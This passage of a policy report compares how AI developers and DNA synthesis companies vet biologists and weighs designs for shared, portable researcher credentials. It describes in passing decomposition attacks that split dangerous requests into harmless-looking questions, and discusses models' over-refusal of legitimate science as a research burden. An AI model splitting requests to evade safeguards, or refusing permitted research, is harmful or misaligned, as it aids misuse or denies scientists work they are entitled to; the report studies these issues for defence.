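# Portable researcher credentials and shared vetting for biological AI and DNA synthesis

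## What is a portable researcher credential, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A portable researcher credential is a responsible body's statement that it has vetted a researcher, in a form that several independent companies can check and accept. Vetting means checking a person's identity, affiliation, background and purpose before granting access to something. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) capable of advanced biology, and companies that make DNA to order, increasingly want to know who their customers are, because some of what they offer could help a person make a biological weapon. At present, each company checks its customers separately. With a portable credential, a researcher would go through vetting once and show the result wherever she needed it.

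Biological AI here includes specialised models that predict or design biological sequences and structures, such as the shape of a protein, and general language models that people use for advanced biology. The term "biological AI tools" usually refers only to the specialised models. DNA synthesis companies are involved later, when a customer sends them a sequence file and they make the physical DNA. This is usually how a digital design becomes something that can infect or poison people.

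Portable researcher credentials are still mostly a proposal. Chew built a prototype at a hackathon in April 2026 and tested it only on invented applicants (*Know Your Researcher Bio*, 2026).

### Why the request alone does not settle the matter

Suppose a virologist named Ruth Hallam, who runs a small laboratory at a public university, is trying to improve an influenza vaccine. She asks a language model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, a question that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses as its opening example. She needs the answer to decide what the vaccine should contain. Someone who hoped to alter a virus so that it evades the immune system would want the same answer, and might type the same words. This is the dual-use problem, in which the same knowledge can be used to protect or to harm, depending on who is asking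 and why.

A developer that judges a request only by its text can make two kinds of mistake. It can refuse Hallam, which Wybitul calls over-refusal, or it can answer the attacker, which he calls under-refusal. Under-refusal also allows decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a plainly dangerous request into ordinary-looking questions and combines the answers.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless science questions. To measure the problem, the team had specialists write 542 test prompts in three groups. The first group has 249 prompts on a very narrow set of catastrophic topics, which models should refuse to general users. The second has 144 prompts that no model should refuse. The third has 149 prompts on matters such as general methods of virus engineering, which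 the team would close to the public and open to verified scientists. A researcher credential is mainly useful for this third group.

Developers recognize that their safeguards can hinder legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept them for dual-use work such as virology, Hallam's field. OpenAI concedes on the help page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

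Anybody can claim to be developing a vaccine, so the developer cannot verify Hallam's work just by asking her. Wybitul argues that context typed into a chat is easy to fabricate, and that developers should instead rely on facts established outside the conversation, for example through an identity check or a biosafety certificate.

Inspecting the content works even less well for protein design tools. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, note that the usual search for similarity to known pathogens inherently misses novel designs, and that no current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether the result will be harmful. They instead draw on banking's "know your customer" (KYC) rules, which require a bank to establish who a client is before opening an account. In their example, a tool produces sequences resembling influenza proteins. If the user has declared vaccine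 development as her purpose, a reviewer looks at the flag and lets her continue. If she has declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes, the same output leads to a closer review. Vetting therefore remains useful after the user gains access, because the host can compare her behaviour with her stated purpose, which it cannot do for an anonymous user.

Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that even a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect 0.85% of queries to a general model. For comparison, he cites an existing filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. The burden of verification would be small for the average user but much larger for virologists, who would send nearly all of the affected queries.

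A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot check users' credentials, and Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme fails for such models. It is also unclear how much a language model improves a novice's chances in the laboratory. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial with models from mid-2025 that found no statistically significant overall benefit to novices doing virology-related tasks, but so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed a real effect. Those models are now well behind the best available.

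### The issuer, the holder and the relying provider

Any portable credential involves three parties. The issuer vets the researcher and grants the credential. The holder is the researcher who receives it, here Hallam. The relying provider is an AI developer, tool host or DNA synthesis company that accepts the issuer's vetting instead of doing its own.

A portable researcher credential works much like a driving licence. A car hire firm checks that a licence is genuine, current and belongs to the person presenting it, rather than making the customer take another driving test. The firm may still turn away a driver of nineteen. Similarly, in Chew's prototype, the issuer attests to the facts it reviewed and the uses it approved, and each provider relying on the credential also applies its own policy. Chew adds that a signed credential is "not a verdict that a holder is globally trustworthy".

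One of the main differences between proposals is who would issue the credential. Candidates include the researcher's own university, a body that providers set up together, and a government agency. Feldman and colleagues propose that the university vouch for its staff to each tool host, and that each host keep its own list of universities it trusts. People who know the applicant would then do the vetting, but Hallam's university might still have to apply separately to every host.

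### Five things that "verified" can mean

When a provider describes Hallam as verified, it may have answered any or all of the following questions:

1. Who is she?
2. Where does she work?
3. Is her work legitimate?
4. What may she do?
5. How has she behaved since?

Identity is the cheapest thing to establish. Existing verification services cost under two dollars per user, according to Wybitul. The provider gets a name to follow up if something goes wrong, which may deter some people with bad intentions, but it learns nothing about the applicant's science.

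Affiliation is nearly as easy to check, usually through an institutional email address. It is weak evidence by itself, since the historians at Hallam's university have the same kind of address she does. It also favours some honest applicants over others. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that measures of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

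Someone has to examine the work itself to judge whether it is legitimate. Carter and Butchello suggest checking publications and grant documents and talking to a colleague who knows the project. This takes time and some understanding of biology. A person can pass the identity and affiliation checks and still fail this one. For example, an employee of an institute may want a tool for a project that nobody there has approved.

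Permission is a separate matter again, since Hallam may be doing legitimate influenza work and have no approval to work on any other virus. A credential's scope is the uses, biological agents, projects and period for which it is valid. A researcher may also need permission from more than one place. *After the Award* (2026) follows a researcher at a US university whose team had been awarded a workspace by an AI provider. University rules required staff to consult the information technology department before acquiring even free AI products, so the researcher had to write and ask whether the use complied with policy and whether any approval process existed. This is one case, told by the researcher concerned, but it illustrates how a researcher can have a provider's approval without knowing whether their employer allows the use.

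All of these describe the researcher on the day of the review. Evidence of her later conduct is held elsewhere. Feldman and colleagues propose that tool hosts watch for patterns of use that depart from the declared purpose, with a human reviewer deciding before anyone loses access. They point out that hosts can see how a person uses a tool and that her institution mostly cannot. An outside issuer would be no better placed than the institution to see this. Unless the providers that rely on the credential report back, the issuer that vouched for Hallam may be the last to learn that she, or someone using her account, has begun to do something strange.

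### Three applications, or one

For her project, Hallam needs a language model to help her interpret results, a protein design tool to propose more stable versions of an influenza surface protein, and a gene encoding the best candidate, so she applies separately for each.

Suppose she applies for access to the language model through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, one of several company programmes. The applicant is her university, and she must show that she has authority to apply on its behalf, because a professor cannot commit it to the terms on her own. She gives her identity, affiliation and research purpose. The university must declare its safeguards against misuse by insiders, including a named person responsible for overseeing access. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone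 uses the access in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to agree to this.

The design tool has a different host. Practice varies, but suppose this host follows Carter and Butchello, who sort tools into four risk levels, with stricter user checks at each higher level. At the lowest level, anyone may use or download the tool without checks. If Hallam's tool is at the highest level and she uses it over the internet, the host confirms her affiliation, looks at her identity document or calls her, and checks that she belongs to the scientific community, perhaps through her publications or her ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. If she wants to download the model itself, the host also asks for project plans and evidence such as a grant.

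Then she orders the gene. It encodes part of an influenza protein, so the company's screening finds a resemblance to a pathogen. Carter and Butchello report that synthesis companies often ask for more information about such orders, including documents showing that the institution is legitimate and signed approval from its biosafety officer, the person responsible for the safe handling of biological material. This is more than Carter and Butchello recommend for even the riskiest AI tools.

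| | AI developer | Host of the design tool | DNA synthesis company | Under shared vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proof of identity | Identity document or call | Customer identity | Once, to the issuer |
| Affiliation | Organisation and authority to apply | Institutional email, publications or ORCID | Documents on the institution | Once, to the issuer |
| Purpose | Research purpose | Reason for use; project plans for a download | Biosafety officer's approval | Once per project, to the issuer |
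| Provider's own terms | Insider controls, notice of misuse, indemnity | Licence and any training | Order terms and screening of the sequence | Still separate |

Under shared vetting, Hallam would send the issuer one file containing her identity documents, proof of employment, project description and biosafety approval. The issuer might approve her for protein design and gene orders in influenza vaccine research until her grant runs out. She would then present the credential to all three companies, which in Chew's design would never receive the file.

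A synthesis company would still screen the sequence, and an AI developer would still want its contract, as the last row of the table shows. Hallam would also have to go back to the issuer when she began a new project or the credential expired, so "once" is a slight exaggeration.

### The case for sharing, and the case against

Supporters say a portable credential would reduce repeated work. Chew argues that the current system is hardest on independent and poorly funded researchers, who have no compliance office to fill in the forms. Unlike Hallam, who has a university's support, a scientist in a three-person company does the paperwork herself, starting over each time.

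Portable credentials could also give small providers better checks than they could afford alone. Many biological AI tools come from academic groups, and Carter and Butchello found that even simple registration can be hard to maintain with few resources and high staff turnover. Reviewing identity documents and project plans takes even more money and staff. A shared body could employ full-time reviewers who apply one standard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of governance, lists inconsistent customer verification among the current gaps at cloud and computing companies. This inconsistency is inconvenient and also weakens security, because someone rejected by one provider can apply to another with looser checks.

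However, a portable credential could make a single mistake more harmful. An impostor who wants what Hallam has must now get past three companies, each with its own staff and its own checks. If all three rely on the same issuer, one forged letter, inattentive reviewer or stolen credential could be enough to get past them all.

The other worry is how much power a common body would have over researchers. A researcher refused by one company today can apply to another, but a refusal from a common body could shut her out of much of modern biology at once. Even provisions meant to help outsiders can work against them. Feldman and colleagues would let a university sponsor an independent scientist, but they would also treat a refusal to sponsor as a signal of risk, and a university might refuse just to avoid the trouble. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that foreign users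 might find it difficult to take part in a platform run by the US government. One added that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

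## How do AI developers and DNA synthesis companies vet researchers now?

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer life scientists a less restricted service than the public gets, and each runs its own checks before granting access. The developer usually approves an organisation, which then decides which of its staff may use the model. A researcher working under such an approval has no credential of her own to show another provider. DNA synthesis companies deal with individual orders, so how much they ask of a customer depends largely on the sequence she orders.

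### OpenAI's access programmes

The earliest route is OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program. Under its June 2026 terms, the program is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. An institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the models. Staff at an approved institution get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, though the models still block material associated with weapons.

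In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate language model for biology and drug discovery, and at first gave access only to qualified US customers on its Enterprise plan. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific among these customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

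A large drug company can meet such conditions easily. OpenAI has since extended access to other kinds of customer. In June it opened a preview to eligible organisations worldwide. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reported that those without an Enterprise account could use a workspace managed by OpenAI. The preview ended on 11 September, and eligible organisations anywhere can now apply for the full service.

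OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of approval. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for work at the frontier of biology, and some of its customers also get the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI decides from the application which tier an organisation qualifies for, and a Discovery customer must go through another review to move up. OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly, probably because it asks less of those customers before approving them.

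Rosalind Biodefense began in May 2026 for teams building defences against outbreaks and biological attacks, such as early detection or models of their spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from qualified teams in any country. OpenAI pays for their use of the model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a team's own software send questions to the model.

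The application form for OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks who is involved, what they will do, when and where they will do it, and how they will share the results. It has two boxes on responsible use and biosecurity and one on security and access controls. Each holds 2,500 characters, which gives applicants about 1,200 words in total to persuade OpenAI that the project is safe. Teams that OpenAI turns down can revise their proposal and apply again, but they don't get detailed feedback, so they may never learn whether the reviewers doubted their science or their security.

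Alongside this programme, OpenAI opened a route for select US government bodies and allied partners with approved missions in public health or biodefence. Its users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development against epidemic diseases.

The Rosalind Academic Plan is for laboratories at US universities that have no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. The principal investigator (the scientist who heads the laboratory) or a designated colleague applies. If Hallam's university is in the United States and has no such agreement, she can apply herself, whereas the university had to submit the application described earlier. If the university does have an agreement, she must go through its administrator or OpenAI's account team. The plan gives the laboratory free seats but no API access. OpenAI's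 privacy arrangements for enterprise customers do not automatically apply either, which could matter to a laboratory with unpublished sequences.

### What OpenAI checks and what it leaves to the customer

OpenAI relies more on vetting for GPT-Rosalind than for its public models. It trained version 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names controlled access as the primary safeguard. OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But it does not use automated monitors to block the model's unsafe answers in real time, although it does so for its more widely available models. An impostor who passed the review would therefore face fewer obstacles than an anonymous user of a public model.

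How much the impostor would gain is less clear. OpenAI rates the model's biological and chemical capability as "High" on its own risk scale, which is below "Critical". It did not train the model specifically on virology or on making biological threats. The model does worse on tests of those subjects than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that OpenAI ran with roughly ten times as much compute. In virology, at least, the impostor would gain more from the model's missing refusals than from any special knowledge it has.

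Before approving a customer, OpenAI asks whether the customer has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, suitable governance, and the means to control who uses the model. For applicants outside government, OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance screening, which should catch some fraudulent applicants.

The application itself passes through several hands:

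1. A member of the organisation with authority to represent it completes the verification and describes the research.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and decides on the tier.
3. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation.
4. The organisation adds its approved users to the workspace and gives them permission to use the model.

The fourth step leaves much of the vetting of individuals to the customer. OpenAI requires customers to admit only people with a legitimate need, guard against misuse by insiders, and remove users who no longer need access. But a new postdoctoral researcher in Hallam's laboratory might get access because Hallam added him, while OpenAI knew little about him beyond his email address. For GPT-6 Rosalind Research, both the user and the organisation need approval, but OpenAI does not explain in its guidance what it checks about the user.

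A good argument for this division of labour is that Hallam knows her postdoc and OpenAI does not. But some customers will vet individuals more carefully than others. A second provider told that someone "has OpenAI approval" would learn that the person's employer had passed a review, but much less about the person.

OpenAI keeps checking after it grants access. It uses automated classifiers, signals from the account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It looks for signs of weapons work and for uses or user groups that no longer match what it approved. It can respond by asking questions, narrowing access or revoking it.

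### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which is public and has stricter safeguards, and Claude Mythos, which is restricted to vetted users. In June 2026, Mythos 5 went only to people defending computer systems and infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported at the time that Anthropic also planned to give select researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

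The plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic announced with version 5.1 of the two models in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, questions about life-science research and development that users ask the public version go to one of the company's Opus models instead. Verified researchers can put these questions to Mythos, under safeguards meant for professional research. Verification changes only the life-science restrictions, so a biologist who also wanted help with security work would need a separate cyber programme.

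At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A few days later, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy blog post, described the life-science programme as invite-only. By November, researchers could apply for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic mostly refers to "vetted organizations", but its September announcement also mentions vetted individuals, so it may be more willing than OpenAI to approve individuals in their own right. Neither the announcement nor the Mythos 5.2 page specifies what evidence applicants must supply or how long approval lasts.

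The US government's role is also only partly public. Anthropic describes the government as its partner in developing the programme and enrolling the first participants, which could mean anything from advising on the criteria to having a say over each applicant. The history of Mythos 5 suggests that the government's role can be decisive. Anthropic at one point made that model unavailable. After the government lifted export controls on it, the company restored access for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. In September Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for further US and foreign partners, so a virologist in another country might satisfy Anthropic and still have to wait for the US government.

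To monitor use, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which prompts and answers stay on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and automated systems check them there. If something needs human review, the customer's own staff will do it by default. This protects the customer's trade secrets but relies on the customer to report its own employees.

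Most scientists may notice little difference between the public version and Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the public version's safeguards intervened. That average doesn't reflect Hallam's situation, since much of a virologist's work falls in the restricted area. Even there, the fallback models are capable. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. For that task, a verified researcher may gain more from the relaxed safeguards than from a better model.

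### What a synthesis company asks

A DNA synthesis company checks the customer, much as the AI developers do, and also compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.

If an order contains a sequence of concern, meaning one that contributes to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm, the company needs a reason to make it. The institutional documents and biosafety officer's signature that Carter and Butchello describe help supply one. Ordering such a sequence does not show that the customer intends harm. Hallam's gene encodes a piece of influenza protein that cannot give anybody influenza, and a reviewer who understands this and has the biosafety officer's letter can reasonably send her the DNA. The reviewer should be much more reluctant to fill an order for all the genes of a dangerous virus, even from a customer with equally good documents.

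The synthesis company therefore has an advantage over the AI developer, because it knows exactly what it is being asked to make. OpenAI must decide whether to trust an organisation before it knows what questions it will be asked. Even if the synthesis company relied on another body to verify Hallam's identity and employment, it could not learn from her approval to use a language model why she needs a particular gene.

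Screening that compares sequences with known ones can miss novel designs, a point Feldman and colleagues made about design tools. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants in Rosalind Biodefense, is building screening that considers what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Fourth Eon's co-founder Gary Abel says in OpenAI's announcement that the firm looks forward to testing GPT-Rosalind for analysing sequences and writing threat assessments. The announcement includes no results.

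### How far the checks overlap

The table compares the programmes. "Not stated" means that the provider's main pages on the programme do not include the information. The search did not cover Google DeepMind or the hosts of specialised biological models, so the table omits them, but they may have programmes of their own.

| Programme | Applicant | Evidence | Scope | Renewal | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
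| OpenAI special access | Institution with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls; intended use | Fuller answers in dual-use areas | Not stated | Monitoring for abuse |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisation, through an authorised member | Mission, use, governance, access controls; business verification | Discovery or Research tier; internal work only | Not stated | Classifiers, account signals, some specialist review |
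| Rosalind Biodefense | Research team or smaller company, in any country | Project plan; biosecurity; access controls | Free API use for defensive projects | Not stated | As for GPT-Rosalind |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Head of a US university laboratory, or a designated lead | Separate eligibility and verification checks | GPT-Rosalind without the API | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's life-science programme | Researcher or organisation | Not stated | Mythos with safeguards for professional research | Not stated | Data kept for 30 days by default |
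| DNA synthesis company | Customer placing an order | Proof of institution; biosafety approval for some orders | The DNA ordered | Not searched | Screening of the sequence |

OpenAI and the synthesis companies overlap most clearly in how they vet the institution. Both check whether it is genuine and whether somebody there takes responsibility for safety. Hallam's biosafety officer could easily end up describing the same laboratory and influenza project to both. Anthropic may well want the same information, but it has published too little about the evidence it considers to show whether it does.

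OpenAI's published criteria do not suggest that approval by Anthropic or a synthesis company would replace any part of its own review, and Anthropic's two pages do not mention other providers' approvals. This is only weak evidence that the companies disregard each other's approvals, since they can make private arrangements and a reviewer might quietly give weight to another company's decision. The search for this report did not cover whether synthesis companies accept an AI developer's approval.

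Even within OpenAI, approvals do not fully carry over. OpenAI warns customers that approval for a ChatGPT workspace does not extend to the API, and that a university email address does not bring every laboratory under an existing approval. Some of these barriers have a plausible safety reason. For instance, software connected to the API can send far more questions than a person typing, and the Research tier allows riskier work. The reason for making a second laboratory verify the same university again is less clear.

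OpenAI also checks individual scientists to decide who can get free subscriptions. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers up to a year of free access to faculty members and postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field, such as biology, in the past three years. This checks the person much more directly than most of what the Rosalind programmes describe. The two schemes are separate, and a biologist who passes this check must still apply for GPT-Rosalind.

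Because approval is tied to an organisation, researchers cannot take it with them when they move or share it with outside collaborators. If Hallam took a post at another university, she would lose her access to GPT-Rosalind through her old laboratory, and the new one would have to apply unless it already had approval. She also could not let a collaborator elsewhere use her laboratory's access during a joint project, because OpenAI restricts it to internal work by authorised staff. The collaborator's own institution would have to apply, even if Hallam had worked with him for years and could vouch for him better than anyone at OpenAI.

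## What designs for shared vetting have been proposed?

Proposals for shared vetting differ mainly in who decides whether to trust a researcher and how the companies whose services she wants to use learn of that decision. The decision could be made by her own institution, a common body that the companies consult, a government agency, or any of several approved issuers. The companies might receive an endorsement from her employer, send a query about her, look her up in an official register, or check a signed credential that she carries herself.

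Shared vetting that covers both biological AI and DNA synthesis exists only as proposals and one prototype. But researchers can already reuse an approval in two narrower fields, screening DNA orders and sharing human genetic data.

### Vouching by the researcher's institution

Feldman and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for institutional vouching. It has three tiers, and only the first involves the researcher's institution.

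In Tier I, a researcher applies through the institution that employs her, which confirms her identity, her role and the legitimacy of her planned work. The institution can be a university, government laboratory, research hospital, non-profit institute or company research department. Hosts should automatically refuse anyone on certain US government lists, such as the Treasury's sanctions list, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. The institution uses its judgement for everyone else.

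The host of the tool then decides whether to trust that institution's assurance. It might check whether the institution has a biosafety committee, federally funded research or a clean compliance record. The standard rises with the risk of the tool, so a host could accept many institutions for a small protein model and very few for a model that designs whole genomes.

In Tier II, the host screens the tool's output by comparing each new sequence with known pathogens and with databases of biological function. If a result looks dangerous and the user's declared purpose does not explain it, the host can freeze the output until someone has reviewed it.

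Screening of this kind makes many mistakes. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested a classifier on harmless stand-ins for toxins. It caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of ordinary sequences. The test was small, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 89%. It also concerned DNA for insertion into human genomes, so it is only a rough guide to protein design.

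Even so, the figures help explain why Feldman and colleagues want to know the user's purpose. Suppose users generate a million designs, 100 of which are dangerous. A classifier with those error rates would catch 72 of the dangerous ones and flag about 11,000 harmless ones. Knowing each user's purpose would let reviewers clear many of those false alarms quickly.

Tier III is the behaviour monitoring described earlier. The host adds up signals such as repeated flagged outputs or unexpected access patterns, and human review begins once the total passes a threshold. This might catch a user whose individual requests all look innocent.

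Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers would get through all three tiers. A hostile state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people, and a patient insider could stay below the thresholds. Their proposal also leaves appeals and review deadlines to each host, so Hallam might not know how long a result would stay frozen.

### Would vouching need a new law?

Feldman and colleagues claim that hosts could adopt their framework immediately, without new laws or regulatory mandates. This is probably true for a single host, which can write vetting conditions into its terms of service and withdraw access from anyone who breaks them. OpenAI already does something similar in contracts that make a university responsible for the people it admits.

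The claim is less convincing for the industry as a whole. The banking rules that inspired the framework are legal duties, and banks might well check fewer customers if checks were optional. DNA synthesis is a closer comparison. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not produced adequate screening. Companies that screen bear a cost that their competitors avoid, while most of the benefit goes to the public. An AI host that required a university's endorsement would have the same problem if a rival did not require one.

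The guide also includes a model of how many synthesis companies need to take part. In the model, an attacker keeps trying suppliers until he succeeds, gives up or is caught. Raising participation from 10% to 20% of companies barely helps, but protection improves rapidly once participation passes 50–60%. The guide sets a target of 80%.

Those results depend partly on the attacker not knowing which companies screen. An AI host can hardly hide its vetting, because applicants learn at sign-up that they need their institution's endorsement, and an attacker can then go elsewhere. Partial adoption may therefore protect less against misuse of AI tools than against misuse of DNA synthesis.

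Because vetting cannot reach downloadable models, Feldman and colleagues suggest using federal funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable models under hosted access. They also propose that US funding agencies require universities to vet researchers' use of biological AI, which they think the agencies could do under existing powers. That might avoid a new statute, but universities would have little choice but to comply if refusing meant losing their grants. For the riskiest models, they acknowledge that Congress might have to create new duties. Hosts could start vetting without a new law, but wide coverage would probably require some form of government compulsion.

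### A common body that providers consult

With a clearinghouse or consortium registry, Hallam would send her file to one body, and each company would ask that body whether she was approved and for what. The companies might set up the body together or pay an independent organisation to run it.

IFP recommends a centralised system in which researchers verify their legitimacy once and present the result to synthesis companies and AI platforms. The design combines a shared reviewer with a credential the researcher holds. The recommendation's authors have a stake in this design because Sentinel Bio supports work on such a system.

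One argument for it is cost. IFP cites a study in which checking a DNA customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. At those prices, three companies would spend about $42 checking Hallam by hand, or about $3.50 with AI. Once all three use AI, sharing one check would save them less than $2.50 in total. Saving Hallam's time could matter more, as could the savings on unusual projects that need an expert's judgement.

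A common body could also detect patterns that no single company can, such as a customer dividing a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that each order looks harmless. IFP reports early efforts to build an industry-wide clearinghouse for detecting such split orders. It would compare orders and would not need to vet people, but a common identifier for each researcher would make related orders easier to connect.

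Proposals for AI with hacking skills include a similar outside reviewer. In 2025, advocates of "differential access", which means giving defenders of computer systems better access to AI than attackers get, suggested that a third party could manage approvals for the developer. The third party might verify that an applicant organisation legally exists, assess its security and run background checks on particular employees. It could also accredit individual experts. Reasons for using a third party include its expertise and the developer's possible conflicts of interest, for instance when the applicant is a competitor. A developer of biological AI could face such a conflict if it had its own drug discovery business and a rival drug company applied for access.

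### A government credential

Feldman and colleagues include government vetting as an option for the most dangerous models. A federal body, perhaps within the Department of Energy or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, would vet individual researchers and keep a register of the models that require vetting. Universities could still do the first review before the government does a second. Hosts would continue to monitor use. Feldman and colleagues expect this option to be the hardest to carry out because it needs dedicated funding and permanent staff.

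Wybitul proposes reusing certificates that governments already issue for other purposes. Under his framework, an AI developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and chooses a check for each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can ask about basic science. Users must pass an identity check to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and need a biosafety certification to ask about viral surface proteins.

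The system classifies each answer as the model produces it. If the user lacks the right certificate, the system refuses and tells her which one she needs. If the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange and hold the answer for further review.

Wybitul argues that users lose nothing if the developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. Users who decline verification get the same refusal as before, while others can now get an answer. This is a good argument for replacing existing refusals, but it does not apply when a developer starts requiring certificates for questions it used to answer freely. Wybitul accepts that this would burden legitimate users.

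Wybitul presents the framework as a concept and has not tested it. Hallam might have difficulty qualifying under it. Her question about viral surface proteins falls into his highest category, for which he suggests using certificates for handling dangerous pathogens. She may never have needed such a certificate, because ordinary influenza strains do not usually require a high-containment laboratory. Wybitul suggests interim manual approval for people who face structural barriers to certification. If Hallam needed that too, the developer would again have to review her itself.

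### A credential that the researcher carries

Several bodies could also issue credentials that meet a common standard. The companies would agree on which issuers to accept, and Hallam would present her credential to each company herself. Chew's prototype works this way.

Finding a body to issue credentials may be harder than writing the software. BioFirewall, the project that included the classifier test, is open-source software that checks plans for editing human genomes. It can give users different levels of access, but Mahaboob Ali and colleagues leave the credential issuer as a "pluggable hook", so whoever installs the software must supply one. BioFirewall issues a signed "design passport", but this certifies the plan, not the person who made it.

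### SecureDNA's exemption certificates

SecureDNA is a free service that screens DNA orders for hazardous sequences. The SecureDNA Foundation launched it in late 2022. Some laboratories have good reasons to order such sequences, so the service includes a way for approved researchers to get them. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe this as a certificate system for authorised laboratories. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, worked out the steps partly from the source code:

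1. The foundation creates the master certificate from which every exemption descends, and processes requests for authority to grant exemptions.
2. A biosafety officer gives the researcher a digital token. It lists the sequences she may order and identifies a physical security key that she must use with it.
3. The researcher sends the synthesis company her order, the token and a one-time code from the security key.
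4. SecureDNA's servers check the code and look for hazardous sequences in the order. If they find any, they check whether the token covers them.
5. The company tells the researcher whether it will fill the order.

The company sees the order. SecureDNA's servers receive only a scrambled version of it, but they do receive the token with its list of permitted sequences. Someone whose token includes the necessary key can also issue narrower tokens from it. Hallam, for example, could issue her postdoc a token for two of the ten sequences on her own list.

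Sherman and colleagues found that the one-time code in the version they examined is not tied to a particular order, so a dishonest recipient could reuse it.

The exemption is portable among companies that use SecureDNA, but it covers only certain sequences. An AI developer could learn from it that a biosafety officer trusts Hallam with those sequences, but almost nothing about whether she should have a less restricted language model.

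Baum and colleagues tested the screening itself on 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA length) made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. They estimated that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. Demand for exemptions would therefore be small even if every company took part. It is unclear how many laboratories have an exemption. Hallam might not need one for her vaccine gene. SecureDNA alerted the company but allowed the order when a sequence came from an unregulated virus that spreads between people, and seasonal influenza is probably such a virus.

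### GA4GH Passports

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) sets standards for sharing genetic and health data. Its Passports address a problem much like Hallam's. Many collections of human genetic data are open only to approved researchers, and a researcher may need data from several of them.

A Passport is a digital set of "visas". Each visa is a signed statement from one organisation about the researcher, for example that she works at a certain university or that a committee has approved her use of a certain dataset. When she asks for data, the repository decides whether her visas meet its rules. It can rely on one organisation to confirm her employment and another to confirm her permission to use a dataset.

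This separation could be useful for biosecurity, where the people who can confirm Hallam's job may know little about virology. But a committee that approves access to genetic data mainly considers the privacy and consent of the people who supplied the data, so its approval doesn't show that a researcher has a good reason to design viral proteins.

Passports are a working system. The US National Institutes of Health and ELIXIR, a European network of life-science data services, have both built the standard into their login systems. It is less clear how many researchers depend on Passports, or how often a visa from one organisation saves them a fresh review by another.

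### Hallam's project under each design

Suppose Hallam again needs the language model, the protein design tool and the gene for her influenza vaccine.

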